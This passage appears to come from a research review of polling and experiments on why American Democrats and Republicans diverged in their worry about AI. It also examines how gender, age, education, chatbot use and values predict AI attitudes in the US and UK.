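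Democrats in Congress have also been cautious. NOTUS sorted 256 members by their public statements and found nearly 70% of Republicans generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of Democrats generally critical. The first version listed a dozen more Democrats as critical, but NOTUS reclassified them after their offices objected that their views were more mixed.

### Experiments with party names

Democrats may have reacted against Trump's support for AI instead of following their own leaders. Ma and Miles (2025) found this kind of reaction in two experiments that varied which party backed an imaginary free trade agreement. People supported the agreement less when their own party opposed it or the other party supported it.

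A December poll by the progressive campaign group Demand Progress (2025) comes closest to testing this on AI policy. The group first asked about a bill to stop states from regulating AI, without naming a sponsor. Among Democrats, 57% opposed the bill and 30% supported it. Among Republicans, 47% opposed it and 41% supported it. The group then told Democrats that the bill came mainly from Trump and some Republicans, and asked what Democratic leaders in Congress should do. Of these Democrats, 71% said the leaders should oppose the bill and 14% said they should support it.

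The 14-point rise in opposition may overstate the effect of Trump's name. The same people answered both questions, and the second was about what party leaders should do rather than people's own views. Some Democrats may want their leaders to oppose anything Trump proposes, whatever they think of the bill. In a proper experiment, everyone would answer the same question, and a randomly chosen half would be told who the sponsor was.

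*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) randomly assigned participants to read about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates. The experiment therefore linked the parties to misconduct, not to a policy. The researchers measured support for a ban on powerful AI, among other things. In one group of 1,477 people, who viewed Republicans much more favourably than Democrats, 41% wanted the development and use of powerful AI stopped immediately. Many Republican sympathisers therefore held a far stricter view than their president would soon take.

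Experiments on other subjects suggest that party cues have most influence on unfamiliar policies whose consequences people cannot easily judge. LSE (2019) describes one in which Democrats were willing to back either a sales tax or an income tax, depending on their party's position. They became less willing to follow the party once the researchers explained that sales taxes fall more heavily on poorer people.

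Whether to feel concerned about AI in general is a vague question, while the purpose of a safety test is easy to understand. This could explain why Republicans became less worried about AI but did not adopt Trump's opposition to regulating it. Just after the Action Plan came out, the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that most Republicans favoured five proposals in Congress for regulating AI, even though respondents found persuasive the argument that regulation could harm innovation. *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, also found that Trump voters in Republican states preferred candidates who would regulate AI companies.

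Another possible reason is that Republican leaders disagree about AI, so Republicans who want stricter rules can find leaders in their party who agree with them. Mills and Curi name Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, among the loudest supporters of state regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley is a prominent critic of AI.

Arguments about AI that named no party moved people's opinions closer together. In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues showed some of their 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy an imaginary political statement about AI and automation. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The gap between people narrowed because each statement had more effect on those who had started out with the opposite view.

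This result suggests that the gap between the parties would have stayed small if Americans had just heard more arguments from both sides since 2024. But the gap grew, perhaps because people notice who is making an argument, or because they mostly hear arguments from their own side.

Views of particular companies also seem to follow Trump's relations with them. OpenAI has a much better reputation among Republicans than among Democrats, but Anthropic has almost the same reputation in both parties. As The Washington Times notes, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The survey has no earlier figures for Anthropic, so its ratings may have been similar in both parties before the dispute.

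### Control of the presidency

After the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Trump, Republicans became more confident in the government's ability to regulate AI and Democrats became less confident, as this explanation predicts.

An experiment on farming shows that this effect can occur even when the policy stays the same. The Environmental Protection Agency endorsed spraying citrus crops with antibiotics under both Trump and Biden, so Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025) could truthfully attribute the endorsement to either administration. They gave all 5,566 participants the same scientific arguments. People supported the spraying less when they read that the other party's administration had endorsed it.

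The participants' opinion of the spraying itself changed, so control of the presidency could also affect how people feel about AI in general. A Democrat who doubts that Trump's officials will restrain AI companies has reason to expect more harm from AI. If this is the main cause, the gap between the parties should be wider for harms that regulators could prevent, such as lost privacy, than for harms they could do little about.

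The explanation fits confidence in regulation better than it fits general concern. The share of Democrats who lack confidence in the government's regulation of AI rose by 20 points between 2024 and February 2026, but the share more concerned than excited about AI rose by only 5 points between 2023 and June 2025. The dates differ, but most Democrats who lost confidence probably did not also become more concerned than excited.

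Evidence from Trump's first term is a bigger problem for this explanation. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, cites a survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe which found that Democrats supported the development of AI more than Republicans did in 2018. If people were always more favourable to AI when their own party held the presidency, Republicans should have been more supportive. The explanation could still hold if few people in 2018 thought of AI as something the president influenced. But then holding the presidency would matter only once a president had become associated with AI, which is close to the explanation based on party cues.

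Jones suggests that people may see more to gain from powerful new technologies when their party is in power. Jones also mentions that Republicans may have liked AI more as it became more commercial, and that Democrats may have liked it less as they came to associate it with Elon Musk.

### Links to older disputes

A new issue can divide the parties once people connect it to something they already disagree about. Jacobson and colleagues studied how this happened in state legislatures by surveying 129 legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022 and examining debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Only about 2% of the legislators invited to the survey took part, so the debates are an important check on its results.

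At first, AI did not belong to any established area of policy. Legislators could present an AI bill as part of whichever area was least controversial, a tactic that Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". Cooperation between the parties became harder as AI became part of areas associated with one party, as lobbyists organised, and as proposals moved from general principles to stronger rules. Research that Jacobson and colleagues cite found that both parties supported using AI to plan for natural disasters but disagreed over consumer protection.

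Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society told NOTUS that Democrats have reason to dislike AI because it can look like an attack on organised labour, its data centres may worsen climate change, and technology companies have publicly aligned themselves with the Trump administration. Republicans in Congress more often connect AI to economic growth and competition with China. These associations could make Democrats more worried about AI and Republicans less worried.

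There is some evidence that the public increasingly connects AI with the environment. Jones invited participants to explain their answers in their own words, and the odds that they mentioned water or electricity rose about 6.5-fold each year. At that rate, a share of 1% would grow to about 6% in a year. Jones does not report these mentions by party.

Opinions about AI's economic effects also match existing political divisions. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would win and lose from AI, and sorted their answers into four sets of beliefs. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that people who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred policies that help workers adapt. These beliefs were related to party preferences.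 But a single survey cannot show whether people's beliefs about AI came from their politics or from something else, such as their work.

Links to older disputes don't fully explain the timing, since Democrats disliked corporate power and worried about climate change long before they became the party more worried about AI. If these links explain the shift, something must have strengthened them around 2025, such as the boom in data centres or AI companies' support for Trump. Some links should also have made Republicans warier. For example, many people in both parties think popular chatbots lean to the left.

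### Conservatism as a fixed cause

In 2021, it seemed that conservatives might be warier of AI by temperament. Noah Castelo and Adrian Ward argued in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* that conservatives are more sensitive to threats and uncertainty, and so see more risk in AI when its mistakes would be serious.

In the first of five studies of online volunteers, 400 people rated how comfortable they would be relying on AI. With age, gender, income and education held constant, people who were one standard deviation more conservative were 0.13 standard deviations less comfortable with AI that diagnoses illness, 0.19 less comfortable with driverless cars, and 0.15 less comfortable with AI in general.

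The next two studies compared important tasks with trivial ones. In one, 417 people rated 27 tasks, and those who were more conservative trusted AI slightly less with important tasks, such as flying a plane, but not with trivial ones, such as recommending music. In the other, 502 people each considered either a driverless car or a music recommender, and those who were more conservative saw more risk in the car but not in the recommender.

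These effects are large enough to explain much of the Republican lead in concern at the time. If Republicans were 1.5 standard deviations more conservative than Democrats on average, the figure of 0.15 for AI in general would imply a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations between the parties. On a question that splits the public evenly, that would be a gap of about 9 percentage points. Pew Research Center found a gap of 13 points in 2023.

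If a fixed trait explained the Republican lead in concern, that lead should have lasted, but it had gone by June 2025. Conservatism might still make people warier, but some newer influence may outweigh it. People may also think of different things when they hear "AI". Castelo and Ward introduced it with examples such as driverless cars and medical diagnosis, while someone answering a poll in 2026 may think of chatbots. Repeating the original questions would help settle this. If conservatives are still more afraid of driverless cars than liberals are, the original finding holds for that use of AI but no longer predicts general concern.

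In their last two studies, Castelo and Ward tried to make conservatives more favourable to AI in health care, but failed. They first compared an argument about fair access to care with one designed to appeal to conservative values, which mentioned, for example, reducing the number of diseased people. Conservatives responded to both about equally, and liberals were less supportive after reading the argument about disease. In the final study, 200 conservatives read either a similar argument about fairness or one that also appealed to patriotism and tradition, and the two groups' support was almost identical.

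Concern among Republicans fell substantially between 2023 and 2025, so conservatives' views of AI can change, even though a 150-word text that appealed to their values did not change them. Who makes an argument may matter more than the argument itself, which would fit party cues. But years of political news also have much more influence than one short text from a stranger.

### Who belongs to each party

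Democrats use AI at work more than Republicans do, largely because the two parties are made up of different kinds of workers. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) analysed 34,749 responses from 17,369 workers aged 25 to 65 in Gallup's probability-based Workforce Panel. They counted independents as supporters of the party they had most recently named, and left out people who had only ever called themselves independent.

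The table shows the percentage of workers in each party who used AI in their job daily or a few times a week.

| Date | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring 2024 | 13.2 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| Spring 2025 | 21.4 | 15.5 | 5.9 |
| Summer 2025 | 24.3 | 19.8 | 4.5 |
| Late 2025 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 5.3 |

Bloom and Makridis then used regression to measure how much of the gap remained when they held other characteristics constant. Each row of the next table also controls for survey date.

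| Held constant | Democratic lead in frequent use (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 4.8 |
| Age, gender, race, marriage and children | 4.1 |
| Education | 0.8 (not significant) |
| Occupation | 1.6 (borderline) |
| Industry | 2.3 |
| All of these | −2.1 |

Education accounts for most of the gap. Among these workers, 57% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans had a degree, and graduates were 16.2 points more likely to use AI frequently than people who had never been to college. The 27-point difference in degrees therefore adds about 4.4 points to the gap (27% × 16.2). Republicans were more likely to have some college education without a degree, which narrows the gap by about 0.4 points. The remaining gap is the 0.8 points in the table.

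With education, type of job and other factors held constant, Democrats were only about 2 points less likely than Republicans to use AI frequently.

These results measure AI use rather than worry about AI. Bloom and Makridis also asked workers how likely technology or AI was to eliminate their job within five years. Among Democrats, 14.1% thought it somewhat or very likely, compared with 13.1% of Republicans. That difference could easily be due to chance, even though Democrats worked in somewhat more exposed occupations.

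The parties may have moved apart on this since then. Axios (2026) reports a survey in which 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. That question is broader, because AI could lower someone's pay without eliminating the job.

Education cannot explain why Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI in general, because graduates are less worried than other people. Democrats are 27 points more likely than Republicans to have a degree. If graduates are about 9 points less likely to feel more concerned than excited about AI, this gap in education should make Democrats about 2 points less likely to feel that way.

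Axios suggests that age may be part of the reason, since younger voters lean Democratic and have become more anxious about entry-level jobs. But age explains little of the change up to 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, concern rose by 5 points among adults under 30 and fell by 7 among those aged 50 to 64. If the share of people under 30 were 10 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and the share aged 50 to 64 were 10 points lower, these trends would have moved the parties only 1.2 points relative to each other (10% of the 12-point difference between the age groups), compared with the actual change of 14.

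People changing parties cannot explain much of the shift either. Even if a tenth of Republicans in 2025 were newcomers with typical Democratic views, they would account for only about 1 point of the 9-point fall in Republican concern since 2023. For departures alone to cause that fall, about 18% of Republicans, all of them more concerned than excited, would have had to leave the party in two years. Most of the change must therefore have come from people who stayed in their party and changed their minds.

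### What would decide between the explanations

Interviews with the same people over several years would show whether party or opinion changes first. If Republicans become less worried after their leaders praise AI, they are probably taking cues from those leaders. The party's average opinion could also shift because its membership is changing, which would show up as worried Republicans leaving the party but keeping their views. Gallup could do this with its Workforce Panel, since about 70% of the people in Bloom and Makridis's sample answered at least twice. Political scientists already use repeated interviews to study cues. For example, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* (Barber and Pope, 2023) used a two-wave survey to test whether people follow their party less on issues they consider important.

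An experiment could separate the effect of leaders' cues from the effect of links to older disputes. Researchers could describe the same safety test to some participants and credit it to Trump, Democratic leaders or nobody. Other participants could read about AI's electricity use or its effect on unions, with no mention of a party. If those descriptions widen the gap between Democrats and Republicans, links to older disputes matter even without cues from leaders. A related experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered in August 2026, randomly leads people to think about either their economic or their cultural identity before they respond to technological change. With 600 to 800 participants in three groups, it could miss small differences between the parties.

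Trump has generally opposed strict rules on AI, but in 2026 he signed an order that added some oversight of AI companies. If Republicans follow his cues, their support for oversight should have risen after the order.

The next scheduled change of president is in January 2029. If a Democrat takes office, the presidency explanation predicts that Democrats will worry less about AI and Republicans more, even if the new president says little about it. The explanation based on older disputes predicts little change. But if the Democratic president praised AI, it would be unclear whether Democrats were responding to the president's words or to their party being in power. A Republican president who criticized AI would provide a clearer test, because Republicans should become more worried if they follow the president's cues, but not if their views depend on which party holds the White House.

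## Which differences remain when the others are held constant

Women, graduates, young people and Democrats overlap, so a gap between women and men may partly be a gap between Democrats and Republicans, or the reverse. When researchers analyse several characteristics together, women still worry more about AI than men do. Age and politics are also still linked to worry in some studies, but education has little connection with it. Even together, these characteristics are a poor guide to what any one person thinks.

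### What a joint analysis does

Researchers can use regression to compare women and men who are alike in age, education and politics without finding exact matches. They usually assume that the gender gap is the same size at every age and in every party, and use everyone's answers to estimate it. Adjusting for other differences can change a gap greatly. For example, Bloom and Makridis found that Democrats' lead in using AI at work reversed after adjustment.

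For yes-or-no answers, researchers often report odds ratios. The odds of being worried are the share of people who are worried divided by the share who are not. If 73% of women and 66% of men are worried, the odds are about 2.7 for women (73 ÷ 27) and 1.9 for men (66 ÷ 34), so the odds ratio for men compared with women is about 0.7. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Men in this example are about 10% less likely than women to be worried, because 66% is about nine-tenths of 73%, and not 30% less likely, as a ratio of 0.7 might suggest.

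Holding chatbot use, trust or occupation constant can remove part of a real gap between groups. For example, women may worry more because they use chatbots less, and Democrats may worry more because they distrust technology companies. Worry may also reduce use and trust, since worried people may avoid chatbots. Researchers can address this by publishing results with and without these controls, but many publish only the results with them.

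### Worry about chatbots in the United Kingdom

Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 British adults through the website Prolific in December 2025. Of these, 70% said they felt worried about the risks of AI chatbots, and 77% said they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits. On a scale from 0 (chatbots will do more harm than good) to 100 (more good than harm), the average answer was 57.

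The table gives results from three regressions, each holding the other characteristics in the table constant. Politics is a person's own position on a scale from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right).

| Characteristic | Worried (odds ratio) | Enthusiastic (odds ratio) | Overall view (points out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses chatbots at least weekly | 0.35 | 6.82 | +18.9 |
| Man | 0.71 | 1.28 | +7.4 |
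| Each additional decade of age | 0.88 | 0.97 (not significant) | +1.7 |
| Each 10 points to the right | 0.92 | 1.12 | +1.1 |
| Has a degree | 1.17 (not significant) | 0.96 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |

Regular chatbot use has by far the strongest link with worry. About 68% of the sample used chatbots at least weekly, so an odds ratio of 0.35 implies that roughly 63% of regular users and 83% of others were worried, a gap of 20 points. The odds ratio for men implies a gap of about 7 points.

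The differences by age and politics look small because each ratio covers only one decade of age or 10 points on the political scale. Over five decades, the age ratio becomes 0.88⁵, or about 0.53. This implies that about 75% of 25-year-olds and 62% of 75-year-olds would be worried if they used chatbots equally often. Over 50 points, from well left of centre to well right of it, the political ratio becomes 0.92⁵, or about 0.66. If 74% of people on the left were worried, about 65% of those on the right would be.

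The link with regular use is probably not typical of the country. In this sample, 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. People who take online surveys but rarely use chatbots may be avoiding them on purpose, which would make the gap in attitudes between regular users and others unusually wide.

### How the British results compare with American ones

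The gender difference runs in the same direction in Britain and the United States. The British political difference matches the American one in 2026, when Democrats worry more than Republicans, but not the one in earlier years. The American pattern has been moving towards the British one. Fox News found that the share of American voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose by 7 points in two years, with larger rises among voters under 30 (13 points), liberals (13) and women (9).

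Age differences depend on the question. Young Americans are the most likely to forecast harm to society, but people aged 65 and over are slightly more likely to feel more concerned than excited. The British age difference may look clearer because the comparison holds chatbot use constant. Older people use chatbots less, and people who use them less worry more, so the raw age gap should be smaller than the adjusted one. If 85% of 25-year-olds and 45% of 75-year-olds were regular users, the adjusted gap of 13 points would shrink to a raw gap of about 5 points.

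British and American results on education seem to conflict, which differences between the survey questions may explain. Americans were asked whether they felt more concerned than excited, and graduates were less likely than other people to say they did. The British question was about worry alone. When Kennedy and colleagues asked Americans about risks alone, graduates and other people gave similar answers, among those with an opinion.

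American graduates saw greater benefits from AI than other Americans did, but British graduates were no more enthusiastic than other Britons. Holding AI use constant may also have removed a difference between British graduates and others, since graduates may be more enthusiastic partly because they use AI more.

### Profiles of worry in the United States

People who worry about one harm from AI often worry about others, so some researchers study the whole pattern of a person's answers. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* used the answers of 5,255 adults on Pew's probability-based panel in August 2024. Six of its nine questions asked how concerned people were about specific harms, such as biased decisions, impersonation and lost jobs. The other three covered excitement, trust and regulation. Latent class analysis, a method that looks for groups of people whose answers follow similar patterns,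 produced four profiles:

- "AI Ambivalent" (11%) were the least worried, and 44% of them were more excited than concerned.
- "Moderate Skeptics" (18%) mostly felt somewhat concerned about each harm.
- "Concerned Pragmatists" (43%) mostly felt very concerned.
- "Extreme Alarm" (29%) mostly felt extremely concerned about all six harms.

The researchers then tested which characteristics predicted a person's profile. Each odds ratio in the table compares the odds of having a given profile instead of being a Concerned Pragmatist, with the other characteristics held constant. An asterisk marks statistical significance.

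| Characteristic | AI Ambivalent | Moderate Skeptics | Extreme Alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men, compared with women | 1.96* | 1.19* | 0.90 |
| Ages 18–29, compared with 30–49 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 0.88 |
| Ages 65 and over, compared with 30–49 | 0.49* | 0.86 | 0.70* |
| Each step up in education | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Republicans, compared with Democrats | 1.02 | 0.81 | 1.20* |
| Black, compared with white | 1.28 | 1.02 | 1.40* |
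| Hispanic, compared with white | 1.64* | 1.23 | 1.02 |
| Asian, compared with white | 1.42 | 0.97 | 1.26 |

Men and women differed most at the unworried end. The ratios imply that about 14% of men and 7 or 8% of women were AI Ambivalent, while about 27% of men and 32% of women were in the Extreme Alarm group. The oldest adults were less likely than people aged 30 to 49 to be in either extreme group. A regression that predicts only an average level of worry might not show this age difference, because the differences at the two extremes partly cancel out.

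Black adults were more likely than white adults to be extremely alarmed, even though they are no more negative about AI's effect on society in general. This may be because the study asked about specific harms, including bias, and did not offer "not sure" as an answer to those questions. No result for Asian adults was significant, but the margins of error are wide enough that there could still be a sizeable difference. Gottfried and colleagues found that Asian adults' greater optimism persisted after adjustment.

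The result for Republicans compares them with equally conservative Democrats, because the model also holds ideology constant, and few people fit that description. The reported odds ratio for extreme alarm is 0.90 for each step towards the conservative end of a five-point scale. A Republican two steps more conservative than a Democrat would then have almost the same odds, at 1.20 × 0.90², or 0.97, times the Democrat's. But the study's list of variables gives the scale in the opposite order, from conservative to liberal. If the model used that order, both effects would raise the Republican's odds, and the ratio would be about 1.5. That would fit better with other surveys from before 2025, in which Republicans were the more worried party.

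People in the Extreme Alarm group also rated all six local driving hazards in the survey, such as speeding and drunk driving, as more serious than people in the other three profiles did. Some people may therefore worry more about risks in general, while others may tend to choose the most extreme answer on any scale.

### Support for regulation

Different characteristics predict worry about AI and support for regulating it. In the seven-country regression in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people aged 65 and over scored 0.60 points higher than those under 35 on the seven-point scale of support for regulation. The gap between the most and least educated was about as large. Gender (0.01 points) and left-right ideology made almost no difference.

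That regression holds perceived risk constant, which could hide a gender gap that arises because women see more risk in AI. People who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as an opportunity. If the share who saw it as a risk were 10 percentage points higher among women than among men, and the share who saw it as an opportunity 10 percentage points lower, the hidden gap would be about 0.06 points. Women and men differ more over particular rules. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which covered Germany and the United States, found that women attached more importance than men to all four kinds of limit on AI output in the survey, with the largest difference on safety.

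Hatz and colleagues found that party still predicted American local officials' views on regulation after they adjusted for age, education, gender and race. Left and right may matter less in the seven-country study because the terms mean different things in countries such as China and the United States.

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, used a different method, a Bayesian network, to analyse a June 2023 telephone survey of a random sample of 1,506 people aged 14 and over in Germany. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which answers and characteristics depend directly on which others. A computer searches for the arrows that best fit the data, within limits that the researchers set. For example, they allowed age to affect a person's view of AI, but not the reverse. The researchers can then fix one answer and calculate how the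 probabilities of all the others change.

90% of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI. Support was 93% among people who thought the European Union's planned rules were not strict enough and 73% among those who thought them too strict. It was 94% among people who intended to vote for the left and 88% among those who intended to vote for the right.

Cremaschi and colleagues report that the factors accounting for the most variation in support are people's view of the EU rules (32.9%), voting intention (13.4%), and whether they had recently seen or heard about AI in the media (12.3%). Age, education, income and sex each account for 0.6% or less.

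These shares seem too large for a question on which nine in ten people agree. The study defines them as proportions of all the variation in people's answers. Calculated that way from its published probabilities, the shares would be about 4.5% for people's view of the EU rules and just under 2% each for voting intention and the media. The published shares are all about seven times as large, so they probably describe variation in the model's predictions rather than in people's answers. Under either definition, demographic characteristics other than politics add almost nothing.

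The link with views of the EU rules also explains less than it seems to. Both questions are about legal limits on AI, so answers to one naturally help to predict answers to the other.

### Gaps that differ between subgroups

The gender gap may vary in size by age or party, although a simple regression assumes it is constant. Such variation would be an interaction, like the one between age and period in young adults' growing concern.

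*Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports attitudes by gender within age groups. The December 2025 poll for Navigator, a progressive polling project, surveyed 1,000 registered voters from an opt-in panel. Among men under 55, 63% viewed AI favourably, compared with 57% of all men. Younger women leaned unfavourable by 2 points, and women over 55 by 9 points.

If half the men were under 55, and younger and older women were equally likely to have an opinion, the gender gap in favourable views would be about 20 points among younger voters and 11 among older ones. But with about 250 people in each of the four groups, chance could make the two gaps differ by up to about 12 points, so it could explain this difference of about 9. A difference between two gaps is much harder to detect than a single gap because it combines the sampling errors of four groups instead of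 two.

Polls also differ on which women are most negative about AI. In the March 2026 NBC News poll, women under 50 were far more negative than men over 50, while Russell and colleagues found the least favourable views among older women. Their poll used an opt-in panel, which particularly weakens comparisons by age.

Age may also matter more among people who already see AI as a risk. In a separate network for Germans who saw AI at least partly as a risk, Cremaschi and colleagues found that 71% of people aged 14 to 29 thought the EU's planned rules were appropriate, compared with 41% of the whole group.

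There is little evidence on gender differences within each party, so it is unclear whether Republican women's views are closer to those of Republican men or Democratic women. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* analysed Republicans and Democrats separately and found much the same four profiles in each party. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* cites a 2023 study in which the link between trust and support for AI varied with political ideology.

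### How well group membership predicts a person's view

A gap that is clearly real can still be nearly useless for predicting what one person thinks. In February 2026, for example, 68% of women and 58% of men thought AI was advancing too quickly. The best guess for any respondent would be "too quickly", which would be right for 63% of people. Knowing the respondent's gender would not improve the guess, because most women and most men gave that answer. Gender accounts for only about 1% of the variation in these answers.

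Adding more characteristics to a model slightly increases its R², the share of the variation in answers that the model accounts for. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), age, gender, education, income and party together accounted for an average of 6% of the variation in views on how AI should handle information.

The characteristics together explained 16% of the variation in overall views on the British scale (R²). The published results imply that regular use of AI added about 11 percentage points to what the other characteristics explained, gender about 2, and age and politics about 1 each.

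The British study's model of worry and the model of American risk profiles have pseudo-R² values instead, of 0.05 and 0.025 respectively. Pseudo-R² measures how much better a model fits than one that gives everyone the same probabilities, from 0 (no better) to 1 (a perfect fit). Both values are low, though they are not percentages of variation explained.

Demographic characteristics predict opinions on most other subjects about as poorly. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) tested how well age, gender, education, income and left-right position predict answers to 42 questions from the European Social Survey. The median correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.21, or an R² of about 4%. Even the most predictable question, which asked how people felt about their household income, had an R² of only about 22%.

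Psychological measures seem to predict AI anxiety much better than demographics and AI use do. In Uğur and Dursun's study, age, gender, marital status, employment and AI use accounted for about 8% of the variation in AI anxiety, and five psychological measures added another 43%. But one of the five was fear of being replaced by AI, which is a form of AI anxiety. Also, the study reports a total of 51%, while its overall test statistic implies about 29%, so at least one of the reported figures is wrong.

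Broad values do not predict people's views of AI much better than demographics do. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries. They divided people into 11 groups by their values and social position, without using any answers about AI, and then compared the groups' views of it. Among those who gave a view, the share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged from 49% among religious social traditionalists to 62% among secular people who value private choice, but group membership accounted for only 0.7% of the variation between individuals.

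People who thought science and technology were making the world better were more likely to think AI was good for humanity. Answers to this single question were the best predictor in the combined data. They ranked among the ten best predictors in at least some tests in all 24 countries, while gender did so in eight.

Flanders and Nungsari also trained a model on 287 pieces of information about each person, including demographics, values, trust and media habits. Given one person who thought AI was good for humanity and one who thought it was bad, the model gave the first a higher score about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.
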